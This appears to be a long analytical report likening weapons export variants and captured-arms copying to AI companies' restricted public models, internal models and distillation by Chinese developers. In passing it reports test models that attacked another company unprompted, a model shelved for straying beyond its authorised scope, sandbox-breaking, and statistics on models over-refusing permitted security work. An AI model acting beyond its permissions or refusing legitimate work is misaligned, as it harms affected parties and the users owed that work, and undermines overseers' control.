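Iran also looked for fighters in the former Soviet arsenal. Moldova had inherited MiG-29s when the Soviet Union broke up, and in October 1997 the United States bought 21 of them. The purchase included 500 air-to-air missiles and all the spare parts and diagnostic equipment at the base, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Buys Moldovan Aircraft to Prevent Acquisition by Iran*. William Cohen, the American defence secretary, said the aircraft had been on Iran's "shopping list" (Los Angeles Times, 1997).

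The purchase had more to do with nuclear weapons than with design secrets. Iran had received MiG-29s from Russia in 1990 and more from Iraq in 1991, so Washington is unlikely to have been trying to keep the basic design from Iran. American officials said that 14 of the Moldovan aircraft had wiring for nuclear weapons. Russia's defence minister disputed this, but the claim allowed the Pentagon to pay from a programme for securing the remaining Soviet arsenal.

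Washington also got the MiG-29s for its own use. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1997), Cohen described two weeks of C-17 transport flights from Moldova. The fighters went to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, where engineers were to reassemble and study them. Engineers can seldom keep a captured weapon working, but with the spares and test equipment they could in principle keep the MiG-29s flying. The public accounts date from before the study, so they do not include its findings.

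Moscow's ban on exporting its most modern weapons did not prevent this loss, because Moldova inherited its aircraft with a Soviet base instead of buying them. Russia could have prevented it by buying the aircraft back, or the Soviet Union could have moved them before it broke up.

### The drone that came down in Iran

The RQ-170 Sentinel is a small, stealthy American reconnaissance drone made by Lockheed Martin. Iran obtained one in early December 2011, and an unidentified Iranian engineer soon claimed his country had fooled its satellite navigation. American officials said the drone had strayed from operations over Afghanistan and crashed. According to The Aviationist (2026), the drone may simply have malfunctioned.

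Less than five months later, General Amir Ali Hajizadeh said on state television that Iran was reproducing the drone and that his experts were "fully dominant" over its systems, according to Wynne's *Can Iran Replicate U.S. Drones?*. In May 2014 Iran displayed a full-size copy beside the original. In November it claimed to have flown a scaled-down version, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

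The Iran Times (2014) found the outer shape of the copy on display convincing, but pointed out that nobody could inspect the electronics and that Iran had not mentioned the rubbery radar-absorbing coating. Defence industry sources quoted by Fox News called the copy a crude fake. One noticed that it had the same landing gear and tyres as the original, and thought that engineers building a working aircraft would have used whatever parts they had.

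Later versions did fly, and critics then questioned their quality. When Iran showed an armed model in 2016, *Iran Shows Off Its Bounty of Crashed Drones and New UAVs* (Nadimi, 2016) suggested that Iran might be close to matching the original's aerodynamics but years away from copying its internal systems. Weapons hung under the drone would also make it easier to detect. Most versions appear to be smaller than the original. An Iranian analyst cited by The Aviationist lists copies at 40, 60 and 100 per cent of the original's size. A 60 per cent copy has about a fifth of the internal space for fuel and sensors (0.6³ ≈ 0.22).

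The first independent judgement based on a wreck came in February 2018, after an Israeli helicopter shot down an Iranian drone that had entered Israel from Syria. Brigadier General Tomer Bar, chief of staff of the Israeli Air Force, said the Iranians had "more or less duplicated" the American drone but declined to assess the quality of their work, according to Defense News (2018). The drone was not stealthy enough to evade Israeli forces, who had tracked it from take-off. Tal Inbar, an Israeli specialist, doubted that it was the jet-powered model Bar had named, because the video showed no trail of hot exhaust.

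The best-supported conclusion is that Iran copied the captured Sentinel's shape within about three years and had a version in operational use by 2018. There is no independent evidence that it copied the stealth or the sensors. Some analysts trace Iran's whole drone industry to the Sentinel, a claim the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences treats with caution. The timing gives some reason for doubt, because by 2013 Iran had unveiled the Shahed 129, a large armed drone of a different type, and had copied a smaller American one.

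Anti-tamper protection could not have hidden the drone's shape, but it might have kept its data secret. In February 2013 Iran released video that it said the drone's camera had filmed while the aircraft was operating from an Afghan airfield. If the video is genuine, the drone's designers had not reliably encrypted its recordings or ensured that it would erase them.

### Files from the manufacturers

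Su Bin, a Chinese citizen living in Canada, obtained data on American aircraft without physical access to one. In March 2016 he pleaded guilty in the United States to a years-long conspiracy to hack into defence companies and send the stolen data to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors*. A court later sentenced him to 46 months in prison, and the department said that Chinese military officers had taken part in the hacking.

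According to Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, two hackers working under Su's direction stole about 630,000 Boeing files on the C-17 transport aircraft, as well as data on the F-35 and F-22. The material included detailed drawings and measurements of the wings and fuselage.

Drawings can be more useful than a wreck because they give the exact dimensions of undamaged parts, but making those parts still takes factories and experience. Su's conviction proves that the conspirators stole the files, but it does not show that any Chinese aircraft improved as a result.

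Theft can also happen before a weapon is on sale, which makes *a* in the copier's lag negative. If a thief takes the drawings two years before the first sale and the rival then needs six years to build a copy, the lag is 0 − 2 + 6 = 4 years, compared with 17 years for the hypothetical downgraded missile. Weakening the export variant gives little protection if the full design can be stolen from a badly protected computer.

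None of the three protections could have stopped Su. He took the data from company computers, so downgrading or sealing the weapons would not have protected it. The US government had refused to share the F-35's source code even with Britain, while the hackers were getting F-35 data from the jet's suppliers.

| Route | What the other side got | What is known to have followed | What might have helped |
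|---|---|---|---|
| Defection: MiG-25, 1976 | A Soviet unit's own aircraft, and its pilot | The Americans learned its weaknesses in about 60 days | Nothing fitted to the aircraft |
| Change of regime: F-14, 1979 | 79 aircraft and 284 Phoenix missiles | No copy in four decades, and a shrinking fleet | Withdrawing support, which did limit their use |
| State collapse: MiG-29, 1997 | 21 aircraft with missiles, spares and test equipment | A planned American study | A Russian purchase, or earlier removal |
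| Operational loss: RQ-170, 2011 | One drone | Lookalikes flying in about three years, with no proof of stealth | Reliable encryption or erasure of stored data |
| Theft: Su Bin's guilty plea, 2016 | C-17, F-35 and F-22 data | Use by Chinese designers not established | Better computer security at the companies |

### Why these cases give no success rate

These cases are a skewed sample, because some outcomes are more likely to become public than others. A defector's landing makes the news, and a government that copies a weapon may put the copy on parade. A laboratory that fails to get past a coating has no reason to announce it, and one that finds a good countermeasure has a strong reason to keep it secret until a war.

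If rivals obtained 100 protected weapons, the protection might defeat them 80 times, while they secretly found a countermeasure in 15 cases and displayed a copy in 5. Or it might defeat them only 20 times, while they secretly found 75 countermeasures and again displayed 5 copies. Outsiders would see five copies either way, although the protection worked four times as often in the first case. These numbers are invented, but nothing in the public record shows which case is closer to the truth.

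Much of what does become public is also unreliable. Iran has good reasons to exaggerate its copying. Experts concluded that a video of the F-313, a stealth fighter it announced in 2013, showed only a small model in flight. Another Iranian fighter, the Shafagh, turned out to be a wooden mock-up. In 2011, *What Does the Downed U.S. Drone in Iran Mean for U.S. Security?*, from the American research organisation Brookings, called the capture of the RQ-170 a good propaganda victory for Iran but not a major one.

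The owners of lost weapons have the opposite incentive, because they want customers and enemies to believe that a loss did little harm. News reports around 1980 implied that the departing Americans had disabled all of Iran's Phoenix missiles, but the Iranian officer who described the sabotage said it affected only 16. A retired Iranian pilot says that an Iraqi pilot shot down by an F-14 in February 1986 told his interrogator that Iran had no working F-14s.

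Claims that such weapons were destroyed need the same caution. Cooper says some of the F-14s in Israel's strike videos were wooden decoys. The Aviationist suspects that targets in an American video from April 2026 of a strike on an Iranian copy of the RQ-170 may also have been decoys.

Public evidence is more useful when a success would be hard to hide. Mass-producing a copy of the F-14 would require factories, test flights and airfields that satellites could see, so the absence of an Iranian F-14 is strong evidence that Iran could not build one. This reasoning does not apply to countermeasures, because satellite images would not show a change to a jammer's software. If Soviet engineers did examine an Iranian Phoenix and found a way to jam it, the public record could look the same as it does now.

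These cases also provide little evidence on whether the American anti-tamper requirement has worked. The designs of the MiG-25, the MiG-29 and the F-14 long predate the Pentagon's adoption of the policy in 1999, and Su's hackers never had to open a weapon. Only the RQ-170 may have carried anti-tamper devices, and the United States has not said whether it did.

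## Weaker public AI models and stronger internal ones

The companies that build the most capable AI models also have to decide how much to sell. When someone uses Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, or ChatGPT, made by its rival OpenAI, their text goes to the company's computers and only the answer comes back. The model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, stay with the company, so a customer cannot take the model apart or lose it in a war. The customer may still get much less than the company has, because the company can block some of the model's answers, limit certain skills during training, or keep an internal model that it uses itself but does not generally sell.

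### One model with two levels of safeguards

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected organisations. Anthropic's accompanying *System Card* (2026) describes the two as configurations of a single model. Fable has extra safeguards that keep it from doing certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos at first went only to a set of American organisations, according to the technology site tbreak.

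Anthropic replaced both on 9 November with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are again one model. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that it can offer Fable to all users because of the safeguards. Organisations doing useful work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

When a Fable user asks for an exploit (code that uses a software flaw to break into a system), a classifier, which is a program that separates acceptable requests from risky ones, blocks the request, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Most biology research questions go to another older model, Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). When Anthropic introduced this arrangement in June with Fable 5, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*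 (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the dangerous requests. Fable has that ability, but its paying users can't use it for these requests.

Classifiers also stop harmless requests. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing and that its safeguards are just as robust. If both claims are right, more than half of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

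Businesses that subscribe to Claude Enterprise can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws, even if Anthropic has not vetted them to use Mythos directly. They get a list of weak points in their own code, but not a model that will attack whatever they ask it to.

### Refusing and being unable

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, went on sale in early September. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cybersecurity features. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the version for everyone else reviews code and writes fixes but will not create a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw is real. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI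 describes training the model to refuse, adding classifiers around it, and checking for misuse afterwards.

OpenAI's figures for its previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, show that most of the blocking comes from the model's own training. In August the company offered vetted defenders less restricted versions through a programme called Daybreak. It tested how often each version responded to advanced requests, such as getting past a login check. The public model responded to 1.5 per cent. Daybreak Blue, the same model without the surrounding guardrails, responded to 2 per cent, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, responded to 95 per cent. OpenAI says in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* that it trained this model to refuse less because Sol kept refusing even without the guardrails.

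The jump from 2 to 95 per cent suggests, but does not prove, that the public model could already do much of this work. The test counts responses, which can be wrong, and the extra training also improved the model's performance on certain tasks. There is firmer evidence that Astra differs in ability from GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released to selected customers on 5 November. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request", according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. On ExploitGym, a standard test of writing exploits, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 per cent and Astra 42.4, according to the Russian news site The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* ("OpenAI has released the cybersecurity AI model GPT-6 Cyber"). Most of the difference between what ordinary Astra customers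 and Daybreak customers get therefore comes from Astra refusing requests it could handle, and the rest from a gap in skill of about six points on ExploitGym.

Users can sometimes get round a model's refusal with a cleverly worded request, known as a jailbreak, but no wording will produce an ability that the model never acquired. OpenAI's own automated testing has found "universal" jailbreaks. Refusals would also give little protection against a thief who copied the weights, because more training can remove the refusals. People already do this to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights.

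The AI company can lift a refusal for a customer it trusts, as a seller can with any disabled feature. But the restriction is on the company's own computers, so the buyer cannot spend years in a laboratory trying to defeat it, as a rival can with a captured missile.

### Skills that Anthropic held down

During training, Anthropic also limited how much Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 improved at certain tasks that could speed up AI development, such as designing better language models and writing faster code for AI chips. Help Net Security reports that they are about as good at these tasks as Opus 5.5, the next model down in Anthropic's range, and that the company says related skills such as coding did not suffer.

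This feature has been removed, even for customers vetted for Mythos. The claim has some outside support. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

Mowshowitz finds it plausible that Anthropic had a less flattering motive and weakened the model to stay below a threshold in its safety policy. The threshold applies when AI doubles the speed of the company's progress, and Anthropic estimated a speedup of 1.88 times for the new model, with a range of 1.62 to 2.28. Any such attempt would have gained very little time, because the day after the release the company acknowledged in the filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

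An earlier restriction was much closer to Suvorov's monkey model. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it announced that the model would give less effective help to people developing the most advanced language models, for example with systems that spread training over many computers. These safeguards would "not be visible to the user", and no older model would take over, according to the passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. A customer would have received worse answers without being able to tell. Unlike Soviet officials, Anthropic had published the practice, so customers found out at once. After what Mowshowitz calls a massive negative reaction in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic reversed the decision within 48 hours and visibly sent such requests to Opus 4.8 instead. A changelog dated 11 June in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable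 5 confirms that the company had replaced the first version of these safeguards.

### Models that stay inside

OpenAI has repeatedly published results from its internal models before anyone outside the company could use those models. On 20 February 2026 it published one such model's attempts at ten unpublished research problems in mathematics, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Its chief scientist thought the model had probably solved at least five, after first claiming six, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. In May an unreleased model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, crediting the results to an internal version of Astra. In October it published 722 manuscripts from another unreleased model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes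 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

OpenAI advertises models it does not yet sell because its internal results attract customers, investors and researchers. The Soviet Union, by contrast, mostly published figures for its export variants. OpenAI gives away few secrets by publishing its results, since a rival can learn from a finished proof that a capable model exists but almost nothing about how to build one.

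Most of these models are delayed rather than permanently withheld. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted access at first, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). GPT-6.1 Astra may be an exception, as it is unclear whether it will ever go on sale. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI also paused training of its strongest models that month, for the second time in three months. It resumed training in October with stronger protections and the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider.

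Companies also sell smaller, cheaper models alongside their flagships. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic advises customers to use Opus 5.5 for most tasks, Sonnet 5.5 for well-defined everyday work, Haiku 5.5 for simple work in bulk, and Fable 5.2 when a task demands it. A customer who finds Haiku too weak can pay for Fable, so Anthropic isn't withholding anything here.

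| What the company does | Example | What the customer lacks | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks requests or passes them to an older model | Claude Fable 5.2 | Advanced cybersecurity and most biology research | Disabled feature |
| Trains the model to refuse | Public GPT-6 Astra | Exploits | Disabled feature; GPT-6 Cyber also has more skill |
| Limits a skill during training | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Some AI research ability | Removed feature |
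| Gives a few customers access first | Gemini 4 Argon | The whole model, for a time | Delay |
| Keeps the model inside | GPT-6.1 Astra | The whole model | Delay, perhaps permanent |
| Sells smaller models beside the flagship | Haiku 5.5 | Nothing the customer cannot buy | Choice of price |

### Misuse, safety and copying

Both companies mostly explain their restrictions by the risk of misuse. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also changed its launch strategy for Astra in response to an accident in July, when models it was testing attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, without instructions to do so. The additional safety work was supposed to stop both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. Concern about the model's own behaviour has no close equivalent in arms sales, since a tank such as the T-72 does not choose its own targets. Cost explains why companies offer models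 in a range of sizes, but neither company has given it as a reason for the blocks.

Anthropic says it withholds some abilities from competitors. In the June system card, it noted that using Claude to develop competing models already broke its terms of service, and said that enforcing this rule through safeguards would avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". To prevent copying, Anthropic also withheld its best answers to requests connected with distillation, which means training one model on another's answers so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Fable 5 passed these requests to Opus 4.8.

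Anthropic also guards information about its methods. METR spent 11 weeks examining how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with access to data on unreleased models. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them might give others a roadmap for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

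OpenAI has been less explicit. It released GPT-6 Cyber only to vetted customers and said at the time that it was seeing more attempts at misuse, including by groups trying to distil its models, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. It did not say that it limited access because of distillation.

No company is known to have cited copying as its reason for keeping an entire model internal. That is weak evidence about motive, because a company can cite safety instead, which sounds better to regulators and customers than staying ahead of competitors. A company can also use its best model to build the next one, an advantage an army does not get from keeping its best tank. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.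 That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and METR estimates that the company's models are improving only about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Even the lower figure would give a company reason to use a model itself before selling it to competitors.

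### Is a public model an export variant?

The closest thing to a direct statement of the comparison is drkpxl's *Claude Fable 5*, a post on a small personal blog that likens Fable 5 to "the 'civilian' version of a high-grade military tool". The similarity extends to who gets the stronger versions and what they may do with them. Anthropic deployed Mythos 5 in collaboration with the American government, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI sorts customers into the public, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, as Moscow distinguished Warsaw Pact members from other friendly states. Under OpenAI's terms in *Trusted Access for Cyber*, an approved customer may give access only to approved internal users and may not pass it on to third parties.

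The safeguards also make it possible to sell Fable, as anti-tamper protection is supposed to do for American weapons. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz argues that the public was never going to get Mythos and would have had only Opus without the safeguards. On that view, the public gained from the restricted version, as Saudi Arabia would gain from an F-35 with some functions locked.

An exported weapon can be captured, but Fable's users receive only its answers, so weakening the public version protects secrets only against rivals who study those answers. It would not protect against a thief who reached Anthropic's computers, because Fable and Mythos have the same weights. The restrictions also do not follow national borders very closely. The American public gets the same limited Fable as everyone else, while Anthropic's employees and trusted customers have the unrestricted version.

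The purpose also differs from that of most export variants. Blocking exploits resembles the change that kept Ukraine's HIMARS launchers from firing ATACMS, since both limit what the buyer can do without hiding anything about the design. Limiting Fable 5.2's skill at AI research is closer to the reduced chips that Nvidia made for China, because it withholds a tool that a competitor could use to build its own AI. The term "export variant" fairly describes the arrangement, with a full version kept in-house and a reduced one for outsiders, but it is misleading if it suggests that the main aim is to keep a rival from learning how the product works.

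### How far the public trails

A few dated events give a rough estimate of *d* for AI models, where *d* is the gap between the seller's current version and the one on sale.

| Model | Evidence that it existed | General release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | Selected customers had the preview in early April 2026 | 9 June | About two months |
| GPT-6 Astra | Mathematical results from an internal version in August | Early September | At least a month |
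| Anthropic's "Model 3", then Fable 5.2 | Training finished in August or September | 9 November | 40 to 100 days |
| Anthropic's "Model 4" | Training finished in September or October | Still unreleased on 9 November | 9 to 69 days by then, and growing |

The codenames in the last two rows come from METR's investigation. Mowshowitz identifies Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as a variant of Model 3 and presumes that Model 4 is the stronger internal model in Anthropic's figures. The information in the first row about the preview's limited distribution from early April comes from *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI.

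These dates put *d* at roughly one to three months, or 0.1 to 0.3 years, compared with three years for the T-72M1. The estimate could be wrong in either direction. A company may use a model before training has finished, which would make the gap longer. Part of the gap is also ordinary testing and adjustment after training, which would happen even if the company wanted to sell at once. The sample omits any model that companies neither mentioned nor let METR see.

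When models improve quickly, even a short delay in public release can leave public models far behind internal ones. METR estimates that progress is 1.9 times as fast as it was before October 2025, so a delay of 40 to 100 days covers as much progress as 76 to 190 days did then. Fable 5.2 came out ten weeks after Fable 5.1 and scored 69.9 per cent on FrontierSWE v2, a test of programming work, up from 56.3 per cent.

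The gap also varies by ability. For general work, the public got Fable 5, a newer model than the preview, about two months after the first customers got Mythos Preview. By 9 November, seven months had passed and unvetted users still could not get advanced cyberattack skills from Anthropic. For GPT-6.1 Astra, *d* has no upper limit unless OpenAI releases the model.

Outsiders who judge AI progress by public models may therefore misjudge its speed. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the recent acceleration is visible only if one counts the internal models. Western analysts had a similar problem with the Soviet army, although AI companies that keep quiet about unreleased models are not necessarily trying to deceive anyone.

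### Pressure to sell the better version

Arms buyers such as India and the UAE had few quick ways to punish a seller. Most AI customers can switch faster because they have no fleet to replace and no spare parts to order. They can also complain publicly on release day, as the 48-hour reversal over Fable 5 shows. OpenAI faced a milder backlash in September, when Astra's gradual rollout frustrated users and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and promised wider access soon, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

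Competition adds to the pressure to release strong models. Fable 5.2 came out shortly before Anthropic's expected stock market debut, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* compared it with rival products. Fable led on FrontierSWE v2 with 69.9 per cent against 65.5 for Astra, but trailed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a test of business tasks. A company that held back its best general model for a year would be selling customers something worse than they could buy elsewhere. Anthropic also cut Fable's price by a fifth between 5.1 and 5.2. Two months before the release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up.

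Competition has done less to widen access to the dangerous abilities. Security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to TechCrunch reporting summarised by The Vanguard USA. OpenAI has responded by giving more vetted customers access to Daybreak Red while keeping the public version restricted. Ukraine made much the same complaint about rockets that could not reach Russian airfields, and Washington also eased its limits in stages for a buyer it had decided to trust.

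## Copying an AI model through its answers

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, requires no captured hardware or break-in. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all said that outsiders were doing it to their models on a large scale. Anthropic and OpenAI named Chinese companies, and Anthropic published the number of exchanges collected by each company it named.

### From answers to a trained model

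AI companies commonly use distillation on their own models. A developer trains a small model, called the student, on the answers of a larger one, called the teacher, because the student is cheaper to run. The method works just as well when the teacher belongs to someone else.

The copier sends the teacher a large set of questions and stores the answers. It then adjusts the student's weights to make the student more likely to give the same answers to those questions. The loss measures how far the student is from matching the teacher. For each word it is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the student gave to the word the teacher chose. If training raises that probability from 0.1 to 0.8, the loss falls from about 2.3 to about 0.2. Over millions of words, the student learns how the teacher breaks a problem into steps, which tools it uses and when it checks its work.

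Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small, open example in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used a second OpenAI model to translate and process them. This gave them 10,750 bilingual examples for training one of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* ("China trains its AI models on ChatGPT's answers").

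A teacher model can also supply only scores for the student model's answers, which the student uses to improve by trial and error. Anthropic says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric.

Current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Someone copying a model gains more from the reasoning than from the answer, much as a pupil learns more from a worked solution than from the result, so developers hide the reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls it "protected reasoning", the model's internal record for working through a task.

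The copier does not get the teacher's weights, its training data or its developer's methods. The student learns only from the teacher's answers to the questions the copier asked. The copier also needs a capable model to start from and chips to train it on. Reuters reviewed Chinese documents and concluded that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times).

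The teacher's restrictions do not carry over reliably either. Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that Claude's safeguards do not transfer through distillation, and that distillation can help a student towards dangerous abilities in biology or cybersecurity even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. Anthropic bases this on its own research and gives no details of the experiments.

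### Compared with a captured missile

Claude runs only on computers that Anthropic or its partners control, so Anthropic can record what a copier asks. It detected one campaign, by the Chinese company MiniMax, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic could then follow the work from data collection to launch. A missile's owner cannot watch a rival study it in a laboratory, so the Americans could not follow the work of the Soviet engineers who took apart the Sidewinder in the same way.

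Copiers can expose their own customers' data to the company they are copying. Anthropic says that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic in ten days, mostly to Claude Opus, and showed customers Claude's replies as if Kimi had written them. It says DeepSeek also forwarded some requests, and that these contained live passwords for a Russian government database, which the sender presumably expected only DeepSeek to see.

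An AI company can also repair a weakness quickly, which was impossible with the Starbleed flaw. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI saw the first activity in one campaign on 1 July 2026 and a surge on 24 and 25 July, and had stopped it by 28 July. But the repair protects only future answers, because OpenAI cannot recall those the copier has already stored.

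Someone copying an AI model can collect far more samples than someone copying a weapon. A rival's laboratory might have a few dozen captured missiles, whereas Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026, or about 1.6 million a day. A copier can also switch to a newer version almost at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

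### The accusations of 2026

Google and OpenAI both made accusations of copying on 12 February. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its Gemini model, and says its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the model's reasoning. It blamed most such attempts on private firms or researchers seeking a commercial advantage. It named no suspects, and a spokesperson said the attempts seemed to come from around the world, according to TechBriefly (2026).

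In a memo to the US House of Representatives committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said users of accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways round its access restrictions, and that the employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation, according to The News, a Pakistani newspaper.

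On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it also accused Alibaba. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* gives the Alibaba figures as 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. By September Anthropic had accused seven Chinese developers.

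| Developer | Exchanges in Anthropic's February count | Exchanges in its September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
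| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, but they cover different periods, and many of the exchanges were probably not training examples. Anthropic says that Alibaba also used Claude to help build its internal systems, and that Zhipu used it to clean and score data. Some of Moonshot's traffic came from customers seeking answers. Alibaba's June and September counts cannot be added together because their periods overlap. The daily average rose from 640,000 in the June count to 1.6 million in the September count, so either Alibaba's traffic grew or Anthropic traced more of it.

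OpenAI published its own case on 30 September. Over 4,000 users had tried to extract hidden reasoning through 16,000 requests, and OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to the core of the campaign. It said the attempts were "not necessarily successful" and was not sure that a single group had made all of them.

The most recent allegation has the least support. The Information, a technology news site, cited people with direct knowledge who said that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, neither company nor OpenAI had publicly confirmed this, and no public technical records support it.

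### Replies and government action

Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation. At the time, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo. Alibaba had not answered the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when it published Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. In the article, Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, called Anthropic's accusations a "kick away the ladder" tactic. Anthropic accused SenseTime three months later.

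The Chinese government has replied more fully than the companies. Its embassy in Washington called an American accusation in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. On 9 September a spokesperson for the Ministry of Commerce called the American claims groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The spokesperson said distillation was a common, neutral technique that American companies also use.

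Distillation is a legitimate technique, as Anthropic also says, but this defence answers only part of the charge. Anthropic uses "illicit" for covert copying on an industrial scale, usually through fake accounts and stolen payment cards or passwords. The Chinese position is stronger on the law. Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal, and IBTimes UK describes the allegations as mainly possible breaches of service agreements, which no court has ruled on.

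The American government took up the companies' complaints. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, wrote that the campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Officials proposed sharing intelligence with AI companies and finding ways to hold foreign developers accountable, RTTNews reports. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, according to TechRadar.

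In July American and Chinese officials discussed the issue in Chengdu. An American official told Reuters that the Chinese side said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitment. On 23 July the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that sanctions would be "on the table" for covert campaigns that amounted to such theft.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

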